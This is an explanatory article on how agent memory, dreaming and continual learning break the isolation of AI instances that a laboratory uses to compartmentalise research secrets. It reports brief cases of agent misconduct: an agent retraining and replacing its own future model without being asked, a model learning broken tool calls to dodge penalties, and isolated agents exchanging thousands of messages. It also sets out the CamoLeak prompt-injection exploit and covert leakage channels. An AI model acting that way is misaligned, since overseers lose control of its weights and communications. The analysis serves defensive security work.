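# How continual learning and shared memory undermine the isolation of AI agent instances

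## Dividing a research secret among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a file system or a search engine. AI laboratories run many agents on their own research, and they want to keep some of that research from competitors and foreign governments. They can split the work so that no single agent or person sees the whole of a secret method. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation. Intelligence agencies and armed forces used it long before AI. Their analysts see only the secrets that their own work requires, so fewer people can leak any one of them (Fortune, 2026).

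Dividing secret research among AI agents helps protect it only while the information each agent has stays separate. An agent that loses everything it has read when its task ends has little to pass on. But developers are giving agents ways to keep what they learn, so that each one doesn't have to start from nothing. Some agents write notes that other agents can read, and developers train some models further on the agents' past work, which researchers call continual learning. Both methods can give an agent part of a secret that it should not have. How serious this is depends on how much information is shared and whether a model can combine the pieces.

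### What a laboratory has to hide

The secrets are mostly know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It might concern how to train a model (its architecture, data cleaning or training settings), improve it afterwards, or run it more cheaply. The definition excludes raw datasets and the trained model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with its input.

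Such insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year (2 to the power 12/8 is about 2.8). With the necessary chips, data and engineers, a thief who steals the training method can apply it to every later generation of models, whereas stealing a model's weights provides only one working model.

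Laboratories guard this knowledge. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

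Weights are easy to locate because they are very large files that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. An insight may exist at once in code, an internal document, a chat message and the memories of several researchers. It may also be tiny. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't count on its most important secrets being the ones that are hardest to steal.

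### Compartments for human staff

A laboratory that can't keep an insight in one place can still limit how many people and machines hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the central principle of their framework, which defines five security levels. Each level is matched to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker and approximate resources | Separation between compartments |
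|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | A professional opportunist with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know: managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A crime syndicate with ten professionals and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments with codewords, access lists that software enforces, and monitoring of what passes between them |
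| 4 | A leading state cyber unit with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and few or no shared databases, file systems and services |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Physically separate facilities, no staff working in two top compartments, and formal review of transfers, with cooling-off periods where appropriate |

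A cooling-off period is a wait between leaving one compartment and joining another. A laboratory needs one because revoking a researcher's access doesn't erase what they know, so the laboratory can only control where they go next and when.

The report follows one request through all the levels. At an imaginary company, the training team has found a recipe that reaches a given capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so that she can decide which data to collect next. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company's systems are better protected, but she can still open the training team's repository and read everything.

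From level 2 on, Dr. Chen no longer gets the recipe. At level 2 her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. At level 3 a researcher inside the training compartment writes a summary that reveals neither the techniques nor the settings, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. At level 4 two authorised people must approve the transfer, the copy carries a marker unique to its recipient, and the operating system tags any document that Dr. Chen derives from it. At level 5 she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

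Even at the highest level, Dr. Chen has to learn a little about the recipe to do her job, and the security measures are meant to keep the amount small and known. Suppose the summary consists of ten two-digit efficiency figures. Each figure can take 100 values and carries at most about 6.6 bits of information, so all ten carry at most about 66 bits. That is harmless if the secret runs to thousands of bits, but thirty different summaries of the same kind could, in the worst case, carry about 2,000 bits. The monitoring at level 3 looks for this sort of accumulation, such as repeated copying from several compartments to a single destination.

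Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the framework mainly on the judgement of 20 specialists, whom they consulted through a workshop in May 2025, worksheets and interviews. They also surveyed the literature, but did not test real compartments by attacking them. The specialists agreed strongly that protecting insights requires compartments, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the loss of collaboration. Most came from security work, and the report lists one participant with expertise in AI research. The rules are therefore written with human employees in mind, and AI systems appear mostly as tools that those employees use.

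### Copies of a model as compartment staff

Since that workshop, AI has taken over a good deal of the research itself. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that, according to a September 2026 statement by Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese-language article by 杨, explains that "leads" here means people give high-level instructions and supervise while the model does most of the work. The share had been under 1% in February. Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the measured work, so any compartment in such a laboratory would still contain people as well as agents.

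An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context and tools. The *context* is the text the instance can read while it works: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its tools and whatever it has written so far. A thousand instances of one model have a thousand separate contexts but share the same weights. In ordinary use those weights are frozen, meaning that nothing an instance reads or writes changes them. When the session ends, the software discards the context unless something saves it. These properties make agents look so well suited to compartments.

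A *compartment* is a set of people and AI instances allowed to know the same part of a secret, together with the data for that part. Staffing one with instances seems to avoid several of the problems that make human compartments expensive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on working in two top compartments particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A laboratory can assign its one outstanding expert on training data to only one compartment, but it can run a copy of a capable model in every compartment, each equally skilled and without access to the material in the others.

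Former employees also take knowledge with them, sometimes without realising it is proprietary, and a laboratory can do little about this beyond exit procedures and confidentiality agreements. An AI instance, by contrast, can start with no memory of earlier work, do its task and end. If its context was the only place that held the secret, deleting the context removes the secret immediately, which a cooling-off period for former staff can only approximate.

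The workshop participants worried most about espionage through personal contact, in which attackers bribe or blackmail people, or befriend them at conferences to get them talking. Defending against this at level 5 can involve travel restrictions and even on-site housing. An AI instance has no social life or personal debts for attackers to exploit. They can deceive it in other ways, such as hiding instructions in a document it will read (prompt injection), and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. But a deceived instance can reveal only the information it has access to. The people who administer the agents remain as vulnerable to bribery as before.

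All these advantages depend on the instance keeping nothing and having no access to anything outside its compartment. Ordinary AI tools already break both conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about coding assistants, which suggest the next lines of a program as an engineer types. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its whole codebase, or lets the assistant search all of it. An engineer with no access to the training team's repository might then begin a function and receive the team's secret implementation as a suggestion. This can happen even when the repository's access controls work perfectly, because the assistant has wider permissions than the engineer or has learned from files the engineer may not open.

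Attackers can also cause such a leak deliberately. In 2025 a security researcher demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that used prompt injection to extract source code and secrets from victims' private repositories. Copilot Chat had access to those private files, whereas material used in training ends up in the model's weights, where file permissions no longer protect it. Fortune claimed that, with the right prompting, an outsider could extract any confidential file a model had touched in training. "Any" is probably too strong, since models retain some of their training text much better than the rest, but a laboratory can't easily tell in advance which parts a model will retain.

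Some of the framework's rules apply here, though they weren't written for a workforce of agents. At level 2, a laboratory must review any use of insight documents as training data and confine the resulting models to the same security boundary. If that boundary is the whole company, a single model can be trained on every team's work as long as outsiders can't use it, and the model could then carry knowledge from team to team. If each compartment is its own boundary, the rule implies a separate model for each. Level 4 bans coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. An assistant on the company's own machines would comply with that ban even if it served every compartment, but it would conflict with the level 4 requirement to reduce or eliminate shared services.

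### A recipe in three fragments

To put numbers on these leaks, suppose a laboratory has a *recipe*, the full set of techniques and settings whose combination is the secret. The laboratory divides it into three *fragments*. Compartment A holds the model's architecture, or internal design. Compartment B holds the data mixture, which is how much text of each kind goes into training. Compartment C holds the training schedule, which includes settings such as how fast the weights change at each stage.

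Each fragment contains about 2,000 bits of information that a well-informed outsider could not work out from published research. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one value out of a million takes about 20 such answers, so a fragment with 100 settings would reach this size if each setting had about a million equally plausible values. At eight bits per character, 2,000 bits is 250 characters of plain text, or two to three sentences, and the entire recipe would fit in a short paragraph. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, more than two billion times as much as the recipe. A limit on how much data an instance may send or save would therefore make the model hard to steal but do almost nothing to protect the recipe.

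The example assumes that the recipe can be divided so that knowing one fragment does not give away another. Real recipes divide less cleanly. Dr. Chen had to ask about the training method because the best choice of data depended on it, and agents in A, B and C would sometimes need sanitised summaries from one another for the same reason. The laboratory must also bring the fragments together to train anything. For level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe build systems that assemble the sensitive components only when a job runs, and afterwards remove the assembled version or restrict access to it. In the example, the laboratory can trust the coordinating agent that hands out the tasks.

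The adversary wants all three fragments and has access to one instance in A. In the stronger version, the adversary controls that instance, reads everything in its context and uses its tools and permissions. This adversary could be a bribed employee or a hacker with stolen credentials. In the weaker version, the adversary can only send the instance questions and read its answers. In both versions, the adversary cannot read the contexts of instances in B or C, break the encryption between compartments or corrupt the coordinator.

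An adversary who controls the instance in A gets the architecture, because the instance needs it for its work. That leaves the 4,000 bits in the other two fragments, which are far too many to guess. If every instance starts from the same frozen weights with an empty context, and the compartments share no storage, the instance in A has only the approved summaries as a source of information about those fragments. One summary from B and one from C, each containing ten two-digit figures, reveal at most about 130 of the 4,000 bits. To get the rest, the adversary needs *retained state*, which is anything that outlives a session and can affect a later one, such as a note in a common memory or a change to the weights that the three compartments share.

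## How agents keep what they learn after deployment

*Deployment-time learning* is a lasting change to an agent that comes from its work after release. The change can be in the model's weights or outside them, such as in a file of notes that the software loads at the start of the next session. An agent that reads a long manual and applies it for the rest of a task has not learned in this sense unless it saves something, such as a summary, for use in a later session.

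*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that accumulate information like this. It points out that an agent that resets after every task is much easier to reason about, since a designer has to check only its current instructions and permissions. Once an agent keeps information between tasks, its instructions no longer show everything it knows. A laboratory that compartmentalizes its agents' work would also have to check what earlier sessions stored and who else could write to the same memory.

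### Notes, skills and weights

Agents can keep lessons as text, as code or as numbers inside the model.

| What changes | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it takes effect | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory entries | An instance during its work, or a program that reviews past sessions | Any instance with access to the store | The next time an instance opens the note | Yes |
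| Skill files and tools | An instance or an engineer | Any instance that can load the skill | The next time an instance loads it | Yes, though code takes longer to check |
| An adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | A training job | Every instance that runs with the adapter | After the training job ends | No |
| The full weights | A training job | Every instance of the new version | At the next release, which can be hours or months away | No |
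| Weights that change during a task | The software running the model | The instance doing the task, unless something saves the change | At once | No |

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with a program that does part of it. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes how some research systems build libraries of skills automatically from *trajectories*. A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on a task, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Skills can contain secrets by accident. For example, if an agent in compartment C writes a skill for launching training jobs, the skill's default settings might contain the entire training schedule.

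An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares the most popular kind to a sticky note in a cookbook and puts its size at about that of a short phone video. Though small compared with the model, an adapter of only 10 megabytes takes up 80 million bits, over 13,000 times the recipe's 6,000. How much of a secret the adapter actually stores depends on the training.

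Software can also adjust some of a model's weights during a task to fit the material the model is processing, which researchers call test-time training. In Titans, a design that Google published in December 2024, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. If the software restores the original weights after the task, the change does not count as deployment-time learning. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) instead trains a model to manage its own updates and keep useful ones as "parameter-space skills" for later queries. These saved updates become retained state that no person can read.

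Usually a developer decides when to run a training job, but an agent with the right permissions can start one too. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that its future instances would use.

### How far a lesson travels

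Suppose an instance in compartment C finds that training becomes unstable when the weights change too fast in the first stage, and records the highest safe setting. If only that instance's later sessions can read the record, the lesson stays private. If every instance in C can read it, the lesson spreads only to instances that were already allowed to know the schedule. But if A, B and C all use the same store, part of C's fragment crosses a compartment boundary, because instances in A and B can read it.

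The format of a lesson does not determine which of these applies. A laboratory can give a text file to one instance or to the whole company, and it can run an adapter for one compartment or for everyone. But separate versions of the full weights cost more to serve, so a laboratory would normally run one version for all its staff, and a change to those weights would reach every compartment by default.

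Consumer products often tie memory to a person, which works badly with compartments. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to cover both a user's chats and their sessions with Cowork, the company's agent for office work (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). A researcher with permission to work in both A and B may know both fragments, but an instance they open in B is supposed to have only one. A memory tied to the researcher could load A's material into that instance's context.

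### What was in use by late 2026

At the start of 2026, released models did not learn from their users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 7 January 2026) described the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying. When ChatGPT recalled a user's name, it looked the name up in stored text, and its weights did not change. With real continual learning, the weights of the article's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, would change as users accepted or rejected its suggestions. The article called continual learning at scale "pretty far by AI timelines" for the most advanced models.

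A coding product was doing something close to this within about two months. Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, and described training Composer on its customers' live work in an announcement that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains the cycle. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with it. Software turns users' reactions, such as whether they kept an edit or complained about it, into rewards. A training job then adjusts all the model's weights to earn more reward, and Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The full cycle takes about five hours.

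Each round changes little. In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But every change reaches all users of the new version, including changes nobody wanted. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Because the model received no penalty for these, it learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. This stopped when Cursor began counting those examples as failures.

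Cursor still updates its system in separate releases and tests each one first, unlike CodeBot, which drifts constantly. This difference matters little for keeping compartments separate. If instances in A, B and C all used a model that the laboratory retrained this way on their combined work, anything the model retained from C in the morning could be available in A by the evening. Jackson and colleagues also mention plans to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would keep an organisation's lessons from its competitors but still share them among all its teams.

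*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* compared Composer 2.5, a later version of the model, with the leading models of mid-2026. On a set of coding tests, Composer 2.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when those models ran at their lower reasoning settings.

The largest laboratories have moved faster on storing what agents learn as text than on updating the models' weights. Anthropic sells a service called Claude Managed Agents, in which agents can write to a memory that outlasts their sessions. On 6 May 2026, the company added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and rewrites the memory (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Dreaming was available as a research preview and memory as a public beta (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Customers can let dreaming change the memory automatically or approve the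 changes first. The service also lets a lead agent divide a job among several others, which work on a shared filesystem. Sharing files this way is convenient for most customers, but it works against keeping agents isolated from one another.

Google uses the word "dreaming" differently, for one part of a method that moves what a model has recently read into its weights. Google presented the method on 27 October 2026, and the paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes its two parts. In "knowledge seeding", training transfers information from the context into weights that change slowly. In "dreaming", the model generates its own practice examples and trains on them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *告别知识截止日* (2026) that a model using the method handled contexts of up to about 10 million tokens and learned unfamiliar languages in several stages with almost no loss of performance.

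This was research and not yet a product. Google Research's announcement, *The sleep framework*, says that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. In mid-November, *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (Forrester, 2026) was still discussing what would follow "if it ships". The most advanced general-purpose models therefore appear to have kept their weights frozen between releases through the autumn of 2026. Adapters, however, were already commercially available. Google's Vertex AI platform let customers train them for its Gemini models when Transformer wrote about it early in the year. The customer normally chooses the training data, so an adapter learns from the customer's agents only if the customer includes their trajectories.

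A laboratory's public products are an imperfect guide to what it does with its own research agents, because it could retrain an internal model every night without telling anyone. Freezing weights between releases only delays the loss of isolation if the next version trains on trajectories from every compartment.

### Why a laboratory would want its agents to share lessons

An agent that starts from nothing will repeat other agents' mistakes. A failed training run can waste expensive computing time, so a laboratory with thousands of agents has good reason not to repeat one. Some of the most useful lessons will involve more than one compartment. Agents in C might see the same unexplained instability every week because of something in B's data mixture, and neither group could find the cause alone. Anthropic advertises dreaming for this purpose, saying that it finds patterns "that a single agent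 can't see on its own".

Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The lessons they kept included workarounds for problems with particular file types and tools. Such lessons would also be harmless to share in an AI laboratory, if someone could reliably separate them from lessons that contain research.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports more detailed experiments, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). In one, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, they wrote and corrected a shared wiki, with each session continuing from the last. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the files. With a wiki from only two sessions, the model's answers met 13% of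 the grading criteria. With the wiki from all 128 sessions and no other source, they met 48%. Searching the original files scored 53%, and combining search with the wiki scored 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

A store that many sessions build together can hold a good part of what is useful in a very large collection. This is excellent for productivity, but an instance with access to the store could also learn a lot about files it has no permission to open.

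Other results from the same work show what models choose to write down. In one experiment, Claude had a folder for notes while it played the video game *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, many of them about individual battles and items, and had won one of the badges that mark progress. Claude Fable 5 had won four badges with about ten files. It left out anything the screen already showed and recorded strategies, plans and rules it had tested. In another experiment, models answered questions about a database, found out the right answers and could leave notes for later sessions. Sonnet 4.6 left unchecked guesses, while most of Opus 5's notes contained a rule and how the model knew it was correct.

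A tested rule that nobody could read off the screen is much like an algorithmic insight. As models get better at taking notes, their notes from AI research will probably contain fewer routine details and more of what the laboratory wants to hide. Telling the model to write less reduces the benefit of memory. When the researchers instructed Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both lost most of that benefit.

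Precise notes can also be more useful. In a test on company acquisitions, several agents summarised contract terms in one shared table, overwrote each other's entries and left terms out. Briefs based on the resulting wiki covered 72% of the required facts. Coverage rose after Claude rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, with the terms quoted word for word. Similarly, a vague summary of the settings in a training recipe is of little use to anyone, including someone who steals it.

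The recipe is short enough to fit in notes that an agent loads automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file called MEMORY.md into every session. The recipe is 750 characters long, so 25 kilobytes could hold it about 33 times. Dreaming can move important notes into a file like this, and an instance then receives them without having to search for them or know that they exist.

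Dreaming needs broad access as well. In the Pokémon game, Claude recorded a building as being on the wrong side of a mountain and kept walking back the way it had come. A dreaming process fixed the mistake by comparing the note with the record of the session. A single process that corrected notes from all three compartments this way would have to read trajectories from all three, which contain far more than the notes do.

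### Whether notes are enough

Researchers disagree about whether agents need to change their weights. Many see the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to AI that can do everything a human worker can. Employees get better at a job over months, partly through skills they couldn't write down. Supporters of weight updates argue that notes can't replace this, because a model with a hundred related lessons in its context has to work out each time how they fit together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

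Others doubt that a special solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a problem researchers find too interesting to leave alone. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more modest claim that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

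Later experiments partly support both sides. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compared agents that kept lessons in their context, agents that updated their weights and agents that did both. Across four benchmarks, keeping lessons in context gave the largest gain of any single method. Adding weight updates raised the average further however the agents managed their context, and the best system used both.

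Some of the evidence for learning in weights is also weaker than it seems. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that even if test-time training helps a model adapt to a stream of text, this doesn't show that the model will remember a fact someone mentioned once. To show that, researchers would have to compare the model with an equally well-equipped agent that saves notes instead, as the paper asks them to do.

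Notes can also cause problems. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that could only add notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* also found that agents with retained experience explored less, which saved effort, but sometimes skipped checks that the current task needed. Memories can also grow too large. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude turned 115 kilobytes of documents into a 203-kilobyte wiki. Better maintenance fixes some of these problems, and dreaming is an attempt at it.

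Whether notes alone are enough affects which defences a laboratory with secrets can use. If they are, the laboratory can keep the shared weights frozen, read what its agents have written and delete anything that belongs in another compartment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts deleting a harmful document with removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But the best results so far come from using notes and weight updates together, so a laboratory that keeps its weights frozen may have to accept less capable agents.

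## What isolation guarantees, and why retained state voids it

A laboratory that freezes its shared weights and keeps each compartment's notes separate may lose some capability, but it gains a guarantee about what an instance in one compartment can reveal about another compartment. Computer scientists defined this guarantee precisely in 1982, and their definition can be used to work out which kinds of retained state break it.

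### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what users can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the theory with giving military security policies a formal basis.

The definition compares two runs of the same system. In one run, everybody issues commands as usual, in some order *w*. In the other, the commands from group G are missing and the rest stay in the same order, a sequence we can call *p(w)*. G does not interfere with a second group if

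out(u, w) = out(u, p(w))

for every possible sequence *w* and every user *u* in the second group, where out(u, w) is what *u* sees after the commands in *w*. Suppose that only G can create or edit a certain file, which doesn't exist at the start. If G does not interfere with *u*, then *u* will always find that the file doesn't exist, whatever G has done in the meantime.

Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. A policy can also allow two groups to affect each other, but only through one named channel, as in a laboratory whose compartments exchange only approved summaries.

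For the recipe, the useful version of the test changes a secret instead of deleting commands. Changing only B's data mixture should not change anything A can observe. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers, and the test has to compare probabilities. Every possible answer must be exactly as likely with one data mixture as with another.

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) applies the same idea to training by requiring that a model's output for a user not depend on training data the user has no permission to see. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) points out that even users who attack such a model to find out what it was trained on would learn only about documents they could already open.

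### Three premises

An instance's output can be written as

y = f(W, m, x)

where W is the weights, m is whatever the software loads from earlier sessions, and x is everything else the instance reads, such as its instructions, files and tool results. (The function also uses random numbers, which have nothing to do with anyone's secrets.) Take an instance in A, and let S be B's fragment. Suppose that

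- W was fixed before S existed,
- m is empty, and
- x is independent of S, meaning that someone who knew x would be no better at guessing S.

Then y reveals nothing about S. Changing S changes none of the inputs to the function, so it can't change the output or its probability. This holds no matter how many questions an adversary asks the instance or how intelligent the instance is.

B's instances run on the same weights as A's, so a copy in A that worked on the same problem might well come up with a similar data mixture. That would be independent rediscovery, which anyone with access to the model could achieve even if compartment B had never existed. The 2,000 bits in B's fragment should therefore count only information that remains unknown to someone who has the model. The precise guarantee is that y adds nothing to what W already reveals.

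Each kind of retained state removes one of the premises.

| What crosses from B to A | Premise it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes, memory entries and skill files | m is empty | An instance in B records the best share of program code in the data, and an instance in A loads the note |
| An adapter or new weights trained on B's work | W is older than the secret | A nightly training job uses trajectories from B |
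| Weights that changed during a task in B, if the software saves them | W is older than the secret | An instance in A starts from the saved version |
| Files and tool results that depend on B's work | x is independent of the secret | An instance in A opens a table that a script in B produced |

The premises are stricter than isolation requires. Instances in A can keep notes on their own work as long as nothing from B gets into them, and a laboratory can train new weights on public data long after B has started. The premises refer to the age of the weights because it is easy to check. To show that newer weights don't depend on B's secret, the laboratory has to know everything that went into training them, including which sessions produced the trajectories and what those sessions had read.

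Recent mathematical work on agents also assumes that the model's weights are frozen. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. The computer-checked proof represents the language model as a fixed set of probabilities, so a given response to a given conversation always has the same probability, as it would with frozen weights. If the model learned from one conversation and then took part in another, its responses in the second would depend on what it had learned, which the proof doesn't track.

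### How much can cross

Once a premise fails, A might learn anything from nothing at all to the whole fragment. Information theory can narrow this down. The mutual information between two things, written I(S; y), is the number of bits by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let R stand for everything that crosses from B to A. If S can affect y only through R, then

I(S; y) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ the size of R in bits.

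The left half is called the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about the secret but never add any, so A cannot learn more about B's fragment than R contains.

Suppose the laboratory lets a single note of 100 characters cross from B to A. At eight bits per character, the note carries at most 800 bits, so at least 1,200 of the fragment's 2,000 bits stay secret, however good the models are. The inequality is much less useful for an adapter, because even a small adapter is thousands of times larger than B's fragment. Researchers have to measure how much an adapter or a set of shared weights actually carries, as a later section describes.

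The laboratory also has to count everything in R together. Suppose a note contains B's fragment encrypted with a random key as long as the fragment, and the key ends up in the shared weights. Neither the note nor the key alone carries any information about the fragment, but an instance that has both can recover all 2,000 bits.

Tiny leaks matter if an adversary can repeat them. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents. A secret could determine whether a security check blocked a run, so the outcome revealed one bit. The software around the check retried after a failure, which let an attacker extract the whole secret one bit at a time. At that rate, B's fragment would take 2,000 runs to extract, which is not many for a laboratory with thousands of agents.

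*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies agents that work in sequence, each with its own secret and each passing its output to the next. It uses the data-processing inequality to show that if each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's own secret, the final output of N agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits about all the secrets together. For three agents and an ε of 66 bits, the limit is 462 bits, while adding the three individual limits would give 198.

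Asif and Amiri call this amplification, but information about any single secret does not grow as it passes from agent to agent. The limit covers what the final output reveals about all the secrets jointly, including how they relate to one another. The final output can still reveal no more than 66 bits about the first agent's secret, because everything about it had to pass through that agent's output. In their experiments, the measured leak rose with the number of agents, from 0.49 with two to 1.05 with five for one model answering medical questions. But these figures are averages of what each agent's output revealed about its own secret, so they don't test the limit on the final output.

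### Possible flows and recoverable secrets

Noninterference is all or nothing. If a training example from B changes the last digit of one weight, and this makes some answer in A very slightly more likely, the guarantee has failed, even though nobody could work out the data mixture from that change. A *possible flow* means only that a change in B's secret could change something in A. A secret is *recoverable* if an adversary can learn its value.

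Even a large amount of information can be impossible to recover in practice. Suppose an instance in B encrypts its 2,000-bit fragment with a secret 128-bit key and leaves the encrypted file where A can read it. Mathematically, the file carries at least 1,872 bits of information about the fragment, because a reader lacks only the key, but without that key the reader learns nothing in practice. Weights might also hold traces of training data that can't currently be recovered, though nobody hid them on purpose, and a better method of querying the model could recover them later.

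Goguen and Meseguer complained that tracing every potential flow leaves an analyst with many cases that can't occur. Later researchers developed methods that measure how much a flow reveals, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) contrasts with treating leakage as yes-or-no. Both approaches are useful to a laboratory, which needs to measure how much information gets through only if a path leads from B to A.

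### Sharing without learning

Freezing the weights secures only one of the three premises. Agents with frozen weights already share files, caches and services, and a shared file that outlives a session is retained state just as much as a memory entry is. The objection that continual learning changes little is therefore partly right.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, showed how little sharing a program needs to leak data. In his problem, a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to that owner. The program could encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary the computer's speed in a pattern that another program can detect. Even permission to read a file can be enough, if the system locks a file while a program has it open. Another program can test whether the file is locked, and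 with three such files the two can exchange a steady stream of bits.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, but he considered this quite impractical. The alternatives included giving programs separate copies of files, fixing the form of the bill in advance, and accepting a small leak with a known limit. Even a small leak may be too much for a recipe this short, since at one bit per second B's whole fragment would get out in about 33 minutes.

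But the file-lock trick needs a sending program that deliberately encodes the secret. In the running example, the adversary controls only an instance in A, and the instances in B are just doing their work. Continual learning doesn't need a deliberate sender, because the instances in B write useful notes or leave ordinary trajectories behind, and the next update spreads them. Memory is also the first leak on Lampson's list. A program that remembers can collect a customer's data and hand it over the next time its owner calls it. Lampson concluded that a confined program "must be memoryless", and thought that most systems of his day made this easy to enforce. A laboratory that adopts continual learning gives up this property, and it can't narrow the channel very far without losing the benefit, since the point of an update is to carry information into later sessions.

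A laboratory also can't assume that no agent will deliberately send messages to others. During an internal test at OpenAI in 2026, thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

### How fragments spread

A graph can show where a fragment could end up. Each compartment is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if instances in the second can read something that depends on work done in the first. We assume that all updates happen at night and use whatever existed at the end of the day.

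In one arrangement, the laboratory trains the shared weights on trajectories pooled from all three compartments. In another, it does no pooled training, but instances in B can read A's notes and instances in C can read B's. The table shows which fragments could have reached each compartment.

| Arrangement | Compartment A | Compartment B | Compartment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | A | B | C |
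| Pooled training, after one night | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Chain of notes, after one night | A | A, B | B, C |
| Chain of notes, after two nights | A | A, B | A, B, C |

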